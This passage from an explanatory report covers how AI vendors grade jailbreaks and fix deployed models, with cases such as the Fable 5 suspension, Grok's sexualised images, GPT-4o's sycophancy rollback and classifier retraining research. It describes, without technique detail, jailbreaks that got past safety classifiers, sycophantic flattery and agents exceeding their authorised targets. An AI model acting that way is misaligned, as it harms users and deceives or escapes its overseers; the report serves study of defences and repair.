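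Anthropic illustrates the effect of timing with Log4Shell, a critical flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and it had found Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high for capability gain, because the attacker would have gained something unavailable elsewhere. If the technique worked only for this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, but the grader could still raise the level, because a new critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of the listed reasons for doing so.

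If somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell, the model has done the same thing in both cases, but its answer no longer helps an attacker because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak is a CJS-0.

This is sensible if the purpose is to measure added danger. It also means that an unfixed jailbreak can become less severe because competitors have released more capable models. If several vendors have the same weakness, each can conclude that its own jailbreak adds little. Anthropic made a related argument in *Redeploying Fable 5* about the report that preceded the model's suspension. It called the behaviour borderline and noted that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, though it trained a better safety classifier anyway.

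The draft commits Anthropic to very little. Its stated purpose is to let companies and governments describe jailbreaks in the same terms. It sets no deadline for a fix at any level, and it does not require Anthropic to restrict a model while a critical jailbreak remains open. Anthropic does set deadlines for other companies in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which covers flaws that Anthropic finds in software made by others. The deadline is shorter for flaws that attackers are already using.

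Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other vendors to join the work, but they object to vendors grading jailbreaks in their own models. They would let an independent expert hear appeals and require a vendor's leadership to approve any decision to overrule that expert. The rule against lowering a level does not resolve their objection, because the four scores depend on the vendor's judgement. A vendor that wanted a low level could decide that the capability gain was zero, which would end the grading.

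Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal with CVSS, the standard severity score for ordinary software flaws, and suggests that AI companies could learn from its two decades of use. Resilient Cyber considers Anthropic's announcement more important for the circumstances of the suspension than for its technical detail.

### The Grok image case

A severity scale is of little use if the vendor does not want to remove the behaviour. The Grok image case shows what can happen when a company has full technical control over a system with a heavily used harmful feature. Elon Musk owns both the social network X and the company then called xAI, now SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. People could use Grok through its account on X or as a separate service. On X, the two companies provided Grok to users directly, without a reseller or outside deployer.

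In December 2025 and early January 2026, reports spread that people were using Grok to undress images of real people and to create sexualised images of children. On 5 January, Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting UK users. X replied by the deadline. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X that week to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

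On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. The possible penalties included a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In the most serious cases, a court could order internet providers to block the site in the UK. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the images "disgusting" and "unlawful".

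X put the responsibility mainly on users. According to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*, X said that it removed illegal content, suspended offending accounts and cooperated with the authorities, and that anyone who used Grok to make unlawful images would face consequences. These measures deal with images after Grok has made them, but leave it able to make more.

Ofcom confirmed that by the end of January, less than four weeks after its first contact, X had put in place measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Mondaq, *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms*, 2026). In an October 2026 update, Ofcom added that xAI had also restricted the separate Grok service around the time the investigation opened, so that people could not generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

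Four weeks is fast compared with most of the delays measured in ordinary software, but here the companies did not have to wait for anyone to install an update. There is no public record of how much of that time they spent building the restrictions and how much they spent deciding whether to have them. Their motives can also only be inferred. Restricting a popular feature loses a company users and attention, and X at first punished misuse and left the feature alone, which is consistent with a reluctance to restrict it. The restrictions came after regulators, ministers and the press had all intervened, which suggests that outside pressure mattered, though the order of events cannot show which of them mattered most.

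Ofcom's legal powers were probably not the whole explanation. Ofcom had said in January that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images within the separate Grok service, because of gaps in how the law covers chatbots. The company restricted that service anyway after talking to Ofcom.

It is unclear how complete the restrictions were. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images of people, even when the user said the people shown had not consented. The article doesn't date this test, so the result doesn't show how well Grok's later restrictions work. After further talks with Ofcom, SpaceXAI also blocked making or viewing pornographic images with the separate Grok service, but only for people with UK internet addresses. The vendor of a hosted system can restrict it in one country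 and not in others, and may do so because only one country's regulator has asked.

Ofcom had still not decided by October 2026 whether X broke the law. Its investigation also found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, which X fixed while the investigation continued.

A private report to the same developer received only an automated reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. The company may have fixed the flaw without telling him, but he could find out only by attacking the model again.

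## Choosing a fix and what each kind costs

After accepting a flaw report, a company has to decide what to change. Fixes range from those that take minutes and leave the model unchanged to those that take months and produce a different model. Companies often use several in turn, starting with a rough one on the first day.

### Why weights have no faulty line to correct

The fault in plexus-utils, the library with the incomplete 2016 fix, was in a single check that a programmer could find and rewrite. If the wrong painkiller dose comes from a model's weights, there is no such check to rewrite. Even a small model such as Meta's LLaMA-2-7B has about seven billion weights and uses practically all of them for every word it produces, so the weights that contribute to the wrong dose also contribute to answers about cooking and tax returns.

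Researchers have tried to find individual behaviours inside models and edit them there. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) say in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that these edits are often narrow and brittle.

Vendors therefore change weights indirectly, through training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for models in ChatGPT. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Staff choose the signals and how much each one counts, but they have to test the model afterwards to see how it behaves.

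O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability behind them, so a jailbreak may still produce them.

### The first list of responses

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues drew up what appears to be the first systematic list of responses to a deployed model that turns out to be dangerous. The mildest is to block individual users, and the most drastic is to destroy the model. In between, a developer can limit prompts per hour, shorten the context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once), filter outputs, stop the model from browsing the web or ban high-stakes uses. Developers can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company reduces prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers in fields such as emergency services.

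The list is mostly about restricting a model rather than repairing it. It has no entry for editing the system prompt, and it treats output filters as one item among many. Since the list was published, safety classifiers have become a main defence, and vendors retrain them when somebody finds a way past them. O'Brien and colleagues also advised developers to prepare fallback systems for customers who lose access. Anthropic now provides a fallback for single requests, so when a classifier blocks a request to its Fable 5 model, a less capable model answers instead.

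The table lists the main kinds of fix, roughly from fastest to slowest. The delays for fine-tuning and retraining are estimated from how often vendors release new versions, because vendors do not publish how long they spend on individual fixes.

| Fix | Who can make it | Typical delay | What it misses | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Vendor in its own apps, deployer elsewhere | Minutes to hours | Cases where the model does not follow the instruction | Unrelated answers, since the text applies to every conversation |
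| Rollback | Whoever hosts the model; deployer if the old version is still on offer | About a day | Flaws that the earlier version shares | Improvements made since |
| Restrict or withdraw | Whoever hosts the model; deployer for its own product | Minutes to hours | Misuse by people who keep access | Products that depend on the model |
| Add or retrain a safety classifier | Whoever hosts the model; deployer can add its own | A day to several weeks | Attacks in a new disguise | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
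| Small learned add-on | Someone with access to the weights | Hours of training, in laboratory tests | Flaws that the safer model it imitates also has | Fluency, and the effect of earlier add-ons |
| Fine-tune | Vendor; deployer with the weights or a fine-tuning service | Weeks | Abilities that training hides but does not remove | Other things the model has learned |
| Retrain | Vendor | Months | Flaws that come from data it uses again | Products that deployers tested on the old model |

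### Editing the system prompt

The pharmacy can add a sentence to its system prompt tonight, telling the chatbot to refer every dose question to a pharmacist. The new instruction will apply from the next conversation. Nobody has to train anything or find out why the model gave the wrong dose.

The model may not follow the instruction, though. Arif and colleagues tested a short instruction such as "Generate safe responses" on several small open-weight models. It barely reduced toxic or biased text, and it made the models only modestly better at refusing harmful requests. A specific instruction to a current model would probably work better, but the chatbot would also turn away customers whose dosage questions it used to answer correctly.

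### Rollback and the GPT-4o case

A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. It doesn't require a diagnosis, as long as the earlier version lacks the flaw.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first edited the model's prompt and then rolled back the update. OpenAI acknowledged that the behaviour could be a safety problem for people with mental health difficulties or an emotional dependence on the chatbot.

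OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its measurements and a small trial with users looked good. Staff monitored early use for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday 28 April they began returning ChatGPT to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

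The repair therefore took about two days from the Sunday, and the faulty version was in use for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even in a few days many people were exposed to the fault.

OpenAI published that post on the night of 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). In it, the company attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. In the second post, dated 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so a week after the release it had removed the fault but was still not certain of the cause.

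The rollback also removed the rest of the update, including work on memory and fresher data. OpenAI was still testing other fixes and planned to change its training methods, so it did not treat the old version as a full solution.

In the pharmacy's case, a rollback helps only if the previous version gave the right dose. O'Brien and colleagues note that a vendor may have to withdraw several earlier versions if it cannot tell whether they have the same flaw.

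### Restricting or withdrawing a model

The vendor of a hosted system can withdraw it within hours. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it generated false information. O'Brien and colleagues note that few other products depended on either model by then. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models on which many customers have built products, because a shutdown can break those products and, in some industries, lead to deaths.

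The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 was on a different scale. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic assessed that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5's safeguards kept these abilities from the general public.

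Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns about the models with senior US officials that week, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

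On Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government export-control order that required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access either model. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the order. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of his letter, describes the government's fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, a hostile state that got past Fable 5's safeguards could in principle gain much of what Mythos 5 can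 do. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust, as quoted by Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

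Anthropic complied but disputed that the flaw was serious. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The software flaws in the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed were minor and already known. Anthropic later found that much weaker models could produce the same exploit demonstration. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing before its release. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, no leading vendor could release a new model. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

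Anthropic assessed what the reported technique had produced, while officials also worried about what a better technique might produce and whether the company would act on it. Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that this bypass added little danger, but weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would hold against a hostile state. Outsiders can't fully settle the disagreement, because most of the published technical detail comes from Anthropic, and The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* notes that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

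More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Export-control specialists doubted that the rules cover models that people use remotely.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Customers who used the model through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft waited longer. During those 19 days, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and the two sides had to review Amazon's evidence, agree on new safeguards and test them. Anthropic has not published the date its new classifier was ready, so the time it took to build the fix is unknown. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, returned to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June, five days before Fable 5. This suggests that the government's trust in a model's users mattered at least as much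 as progress on the fix.

During the suspension nobody could exploit the flaw, so the exposure time was close to zero. But everyone who had been using Fable 5 for something harmless lost access too.

### Adding or retraining a safety classifier

Safety classifiers are small, so training one is relatively cheap. Anthropic trained a new one for Fable 5 to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the rare answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. A different technique may still work. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong.

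However, the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users found the model too restrictive even before the suspension.

Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the limit still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic believes Amazon's technique got into the margin but not past it.

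False alarms are also hard to avoid when harmful cases are rare. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives 5,000 answers a day, 10 of them with a wrong dose (both numbers are invented). A classifier that catches 99% of the wrong doses and blocks 1% of the other answers would block about 10 bad answers and 50 good ones each day.

Reducing false alarms can take longer than adding a block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the work on another classifier, which blocked almost all biology questions when the model was released. Everyday questions about symptoms and lab results were among those diverted to a weaker model, so a pharmacy using Fable 5 in June might have found the weaker model answering many of its customers. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier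 and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about toxicology are still diverted.

For the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using against power grids, Anthropic also promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

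### Retraining a classifier from a few examples

A vendor may have only one or two examples of a new jailbreak, too few to train a classifier directly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a language model to generate more. The model summarises how an example works, then writes similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, 1,000 for each type of attack. The vendor uses these to update its defence.

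Peng and colleagues compared five kinds of update:

- fine-tuning a classifier on the generated jailbreaks and on harmless requests
- having a language model write text patterns that match the jailbreaks
- training a simple statistical filter on numerical summaries of the prompts
- showing the existing classifier the most similar known jailbreaks each time it checks a request
- adding a protective text to the end of each user's prompt

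They tested these with six types of attack on three models, including GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the classifier worked best. With one example of each type, it reduced the success rate of further attacks of those types by 99.6% and of unfamiliar variants by 93.6%. Both figures estimate e, the share of harmful cases that a fix stops. Text patterns did almost as well on attacks of the same type but much worse on the variants.

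All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned classifier, though Peng and colleagues caution that this may partly be because it was trained on chats from the same collection as the test. They also assumed that the vendor can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which may be the hardest part in practice.

The models in that experiment are now old, but later researchers have developed the idea. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that learns from new attacks in small steps. For some fixed-template jailbreaks, it reached its best detection rate after two updates, while Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, needed four to six. AdaptiveGuard learned more slowly when attackers wrote their requests in Zulu or in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits, and its detection rate often levelled off lower. The updates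 did not make it worse at judging familiar requests.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a deployed product. Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that employs two of the researchers, sells a classifier that screens the inputs and outputs of its customers' models. Its staff previously had to find each new attack, assess it, label examples and retrain the classifier. This took 40 to 90 hours per threat, spread over a few days to two weeks, and the team could handle three or four threats a month.

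Staff now confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples, and AI agents do most of the rest. The agents generate about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless. The harmless half covers the same topic as the threat, so that the classifier does not learn to block the whole topic. If the threat is help with gambling, for example, the harmless half includes requests for advice on how to stop. Other agents check the labels and give more weight to the kinds of cases the current classifier gets wrong. The cycle takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

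These are the company's own figures, and they probably leave out the time needed to discover a threat, since the cycle starts only once staff have confirmed it. They still show that a company can retrain a small classifier within a day. Anthropic's biology classifier took weeks, but the two cases are not quite comparable, because Anthropic was allowing more requests and had to make sure nothing dangerous got through.

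### A small learned add-on

A classifier blocks a bad answer but does not supply a better one. Arif and colleagues propose safety policy patching, a way to change a model's answers without altering its weights. The vendor adds a short prefix to every input, as with a system prompt, but the prefix consists of numbers, found by training, instead of words.

A language model converts each fragment of text, called a token, into a long list of numbers before processing it. The patch leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds 50 such lists, which the software places before those for the user's text. For LLaMA-2-7B, the patch contains about 200,000 numbers, equal to 0.003% of the model's parameter count.

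To train the patch, the vendor needs a safer reference model, which can be a different kind of model from the flawed one. Ideally, training would find the patch P that brings the flawed model's word choices as close as possible to those of the reference model:

P* = arg min over P of the average of KL( reference model's probabilities given x ‖ flawed model's probabilities given P and x )

Here x is a prompt, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. To calculate it, the vendor needs the reference model's probabilities for every possible next token, but an API may return only the model's answers. Arif and colleagues therefore approximate this goal in two stages that use only the answers.

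In the first stage, the reference model answers a set of prompts, and training adjusts the patch until the flawed model is likely to give the same answers. Starting the patch from the numbers that represent a short safety instruction worked better than starting from random numbers.

The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the reference model (w) and an unsafe one from the flawed model (l). The researchers discard pairs in which the safety difference is small or the supposedly safe answer is itself unsafe. Training then minimises

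loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p₊(w)/p(w)) − log(p₊(l)/p(l)) ] )

where p is the probability that the flawed model gives to an answer without the patch and p₊ is the probability with it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1 in the main experiments, controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the patch makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. The first stage alone improved safety only a little, and the second stage alone made the text worse.

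Arif and colleagues tested patches in three domains:

- **Toxic language.** On LLaMA-2-7B, a patch reduced the toxicity score by 69%. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable components inside the model, reduced it by 73% but used about 200 times as many parameters. It also increased the computing needed for each answer by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch.
- **Gender bias.** With a patch, models gave nearly as few gender-biased answers to prompts about professions as a version that researchers had fully retrained against bias.
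- **Harmful requests.** On 320 requests from a standard test, patched models gave in about as rarely as the safer reference model.

Training the toxicity patch took 1.7 hours. That excludes the time to choose a reference model, prepare the data and test the result.

The main weakness appears when a vendor needs to fix a second flaw. On LLaMA-2-7B, a patch against toxicity cut the share of test prompts that produced toxic text from 100% to 43%. Averaging it with a patch against bias returned the share to 100%, and training a second patch to work alongside the first resulted in 83%. The best method was to train the same patch further on bias while repeating examples from the toxicity training, which resulted in 58% and nearly eliminated the bias. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that simply joining patches covers several risks. A company that issues monthly safety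 fixes would need a better way to combine them.

The method also needs a reference model without the flaw, so it would not correct the painkiller dose if every available model gave the same wrong figure. Most of the tests used models with seven to nine billion parameters, and Arif and colleagues do not report using the method in a real product. They regard patches as a stopgap between major releases and leave open how well patches withstand stronger attacks designed to defeat them.

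A patch seems best suited to models on customers' own servers, where a small file is much easier to deliver than a full set of weights. Customers of a hosted system could not install a patch themselves, because an ordinary API accepts only text. Anyone who runs the model could restore the old behaviour by deleting the patch, so patching is a better remedy for accidents than for deliberate misuse.

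### Fine-tuning and retraining

Fine-tuning corrects the behaviour by changing the model's weights. In the painkiller example, the vendor would train the model on many differently worded questions, each paired with the correct dose. If this works, the correction applies wherever the new version runs, without an instruction or a filter.

Further training may also weaken something the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A related problem occurred in the GPT-4o update, when a signal added to make answers more useful upset the balance that had limited flattery. A vendor therefore has to test much more than the behaviour it meant to change.

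This is one reason fixes to the weights tend to arrive in batches. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year, about one every two to three months. Each combined many small adjustments that staff had first tested separately. A correction for one drug would probably have had to wait for the next batch unless OpenAI considered it urgent.

Retraining means building a new model, usually with new data and methods. O'Brien and colleagues say that developing a base model takes months. Arif and colleagues assume that vendors release a major version once or twice a year, though some vendors now do so more often. Fable 5's blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 at the end of June 2026, and by early August those about biology went to Opus 5.

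A new model may not correct a particular flaw. If the wrong dose came from websites that the vendor uses again, the next model may repeat it. The next model may also have new flaws. For example, the US government knew about the bypass in Fable 5 within three days of the model's release.

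## Testing and releasing a fix without causing new faults

A fix can do more harm than the flaw it removes if it causes a regression, which is a fault in something that worked before. Testing for regressions takes time, and the flawed system stays in use while the tests run.

Suppose the chatbot gives ten pharmacy customers a day the wrong dose, and the vendor has a fix ready (all numbers here are invented). There is a 5% chance that the fix contains a regression that would cause 1,000 bad answers before anybody noticed, so releasing it immediately would cause 50 bad answers on average. If each day of testing catches half of the remaining regressions, the first day prevents 25 bad answers on average, but the original flaw causes ten more in the meantime. A second day prevents about 12, which is still more than the ten caused by waiting. A third would prevent only about six, so the vendor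 should release the fix after two days.

A temporary restriction gives the vendor more time to test a fix. If the pharmacy sends every dosage question to a pharmacist until the fix is released, the flaw does little harm.

### Tests before release

Regression testing means rerunning old tests on the changed system. Iranmanesh and colleagues built a repair system for ordinary software that does this strictly. Every attack that succeeds during the repair becomes a permanent test, and the final patch must block all of them. The repair system also checks that functions which worked before the patch still work. It counts a test that fails to run as inconclusive, because a broken test environment can look like a blocked attack.

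A patch can pass the tests used to build it and still be incomplete, so the researchers then scored the patches with attacks that the repair agents had never seen. The system's patches blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the software project's official fix stops, compared with 78.1% for a single round of repair. They also blocked 62.5% of the attacks that still worked after the official fix, compared with 42.1% for a single round.

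Testing an AI model is harder because it may answer the same question differently each time. A test therefore estimates how often the model fails, and a small test can miss a serious fault. A model that gives a wrong dose in 1% of its answers has about a 5% chance of answering 300 test questions without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the vendor tests the new version internally, then sends it a small share of user requests, often 1%. If harmful answers, crashes or complaints exceed a limit, the servers automatically switch that traffic back to the old version. Otherwise the vendor increases the share in steps until the new version handles all requests.

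The vendor should choose the limits before the trial starts. Otherwise, staff who want to release the fix can set aside a worrying result, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

How small a rise in harmful answers can a 1% trial detect? Suppose a service gives 10 million answers a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. A one-day trial then covers 100,000 answers, of which about 100 would be harmful if the new version were no worse. The smallest rise that the trial can reliably detect is roughly

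d = (z₁ + z₂) × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the old rate of harmful answers (0.001) and n is the number of answers in the trial (100,000). The value z₁ is 1.645 if the vendor accepts a false alarm in one trial out of 20, and z₂ is 0.842 if it wants to catch a real rise four times out of five. The square root is about 0.0001, so

d ≈ 2.487 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00025

The trial can therefore detect a rise from 100 harmful answers to about 125, or 25%. To find out how many answers a smaller rise would require, the vendor can turn the formula round:

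n = (z₁ + z₂)² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a 5% rise, d is 0.00005 and n is about 2.5 million answers, which would take 25 days to collect at 1% of traffic. That rise would mean 500 more harmful answers a day after full release. But during a 25-day trial, 99% of users would still have the flaw that the fix removes. Using 10% of traffic would shorten the trial to two and a half days, but a bad fix would then reach ten times as many people a day.

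Real trials are less sensitive than this because the formula assumes that the vendor recognises every harmful answer. Nobody can read 100,000 answers a day, so a classifier has to count the harmful ones. If it also flags 1% of harmless answers, the count includes about 1,000 false alarms as well as the 100 real cases. The total then varies so much by chance that harmful answers would have to rise by more than 80% before the trial reliably detected the increase.

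A small deployer learns almost nothing from a 1% trial. The pharmacy's assistant gives 5,000 answers a day, ten of them with wrong doses, so the trial would include only one wrong dose every ten days. The pharmacy would learn more by asking the new version several hundred dosage questions before any customer uses it. A small trial is also unlikely to reveal rare but severe harms, such as help with a weapon, so a vendor has to test for them deliberately.

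Vendors also stage releases by customer. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that a limited set of organisations would receive the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. Staging limits the damage from a bad release, but the first organisations may use the model differently from everyone else, so problems that affect ordinary users can go unnoticed.

### The CrowdStrike failure

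On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The file was meant to help Falcon recognise a new kind of attack. It made Falcon check a 21st value when the software supplied only 20, which crashed Windows. The file had passed CrowdStrike's automatic check because that check was also faulty.

Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's file crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the crashed computers belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike replaced the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it.

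Recovery took far longer because many of the computers crashed on every restart before they could download the corrected file. Someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the bad file, often by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key. CrowdStrike said about 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July, six days later, so recovery took roughly a hundred times as long as the correction.

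CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent configuration files like this one to all customers at once. Customers who had deliberately stayed a version or two behind received the file anyway. The company has since begun releasing these files in stages too, and it lets customers choose when to receive them.

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the policy website OECD.AI that draws on research by the non-profit The Future Society, uses the case as a warning. It suggests that a bad update to an AI model could do even more damage, because millions of applications may depend on one model. The damage could spread as widely, but a hosted system should be easier to recover, since the vendor can return its servers to the old version without touching any customer's machine. A model built into cars or phones is a closer parallel,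 because a bad update could disable the software that receives the next one.

### Frequent releases and developers who wait

After the CrowdStrike outage, a cautious company might let others try each update first. The record of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, shows the drawback of that policy. Claude Code runs on the programmer's machine, where it can read files and execute commands, while the model runs on a server.

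Pik (2026), in *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk*, reviewed every release from April to early June 2026 and found more than 30 security fixes. Anthropic released about 30 updates in May alone. It listed the fixes among new features in its changelog, a public record of what each version changes, and sent no separate security notice. Anyone who reads the changelog therefore learns how to attack the older versions. Pik knew of no attacks that used these flaws.

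Anthropic fixed some safeguards twice. Claude Code has a guard meant to stop it from deleting critical folders, such as a user's home folder. In April, Anthropic fixed a case in which one mode skipped the guard. In May, it fixed another in which a slash at the end of the folder's name bypassed it. A company that had tested and adopted the April version would still have needed the May one.

Most people receive the updates automatically. Some fall behind, such as companies that test each version first or run the tool on isolated machines. Even with automatic updates, a session left open for hours keeps running the old version until someone restarts it.

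CyberScoop's *AI’s constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* reports 16 versions of Claude Code in the first half of June, and six of Codex, OpenAI's competing tool. It says software developers typically wait a week or more to upgrade because new versions often bring stability and performance problems. This is the reporter's generalization, and Pik's post contains no measurement of it, but Pik did tell CyberScoop that some security teams prefer to let a new version run elsewhere first.

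At 30 releases a month, a team that waits a week is about seven versions behind. It also can't test every version for a week, so it has to skip some and test many changes together. Pik recommends that companies require everyone to run at least the version with the latest critical fix. His company, Backslash Security, sells a product that detects which versions a company is running, but the advice is sensible even without that product.

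A vendor could make the choice easier by also releasing each security fix on its own, for customers who don't want the new features yet. From December 2027, EU law will require this for many digital products where technically feasible. The vendor then has to maintain and test several versions at once.

### Fixes that arrive only inside a new model

Fixes to weights tend to arrive in batches, which makes them harder to separate. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The comparison probably overstates what customers gained, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran without the safeguards it has in real products.

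A customer who wants this improvement in the weights has to move to the new model. The new model may cost more or answer ordinary questions differently, and the customer has to test its product again. Because the changes are bundled, a regression in one part of the new model can also delay the rest.

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* suggests that updates made mainly for safety are rare. It covers 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. Only 4.8% of the updates focused on safety and security, while 61.1% could have increased systemic risk, for example by adding features or capabilities. The researchers classified the updates but did not measure harm. Vendors may also make safety fixes without listing them.

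### The release pauses of 2026

If a vendor bundles improvements into a new release and then halts that release for safety reasons, users of the current model may miss those improvements.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in late September. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", or giving up on a task too early. But it did not quite meet OpenAI's standard for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* adds that GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better and handled complex jobs on its own.

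Users of GPT-6 Astra therefore waited longer for a new version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months after the cancellation. It was released on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks later than an October release would have been. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI had said that it would investigate the regression and keep refining the underlying model.

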